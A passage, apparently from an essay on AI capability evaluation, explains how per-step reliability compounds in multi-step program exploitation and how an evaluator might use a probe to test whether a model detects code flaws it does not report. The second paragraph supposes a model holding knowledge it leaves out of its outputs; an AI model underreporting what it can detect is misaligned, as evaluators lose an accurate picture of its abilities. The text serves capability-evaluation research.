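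Breaking into a program is a skill of this kind. The model has to find a flaw, work out how the program uses memory, write an input, run it and correct its mistakes. If an attack takes ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time, with no chance to recover from an error, it will succeed overall about 35 per cent of the time. Training that raises the success rate at each step to 95 per cent would raise the overall rate to about 60 per cent. Before the training, the model had every part of the skill and could access each one, but it did not perform them reliably enough. This is neither a storage failure nor an access failure in the clinical sense.

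The distinction makes more sense for the individual steps. An evaluator could train a probe to tell flawed sections of code from sound ones, then apply it to the 70 programs the model failed to break. If the probe worked much better than the model's own output probabilities and passed the controls, the model would probably be detecting flaws that it did not report, but this would not show that it could exploit them. If the probe failed, the model might still find the flaws by running the programs and seeing where they crashed.
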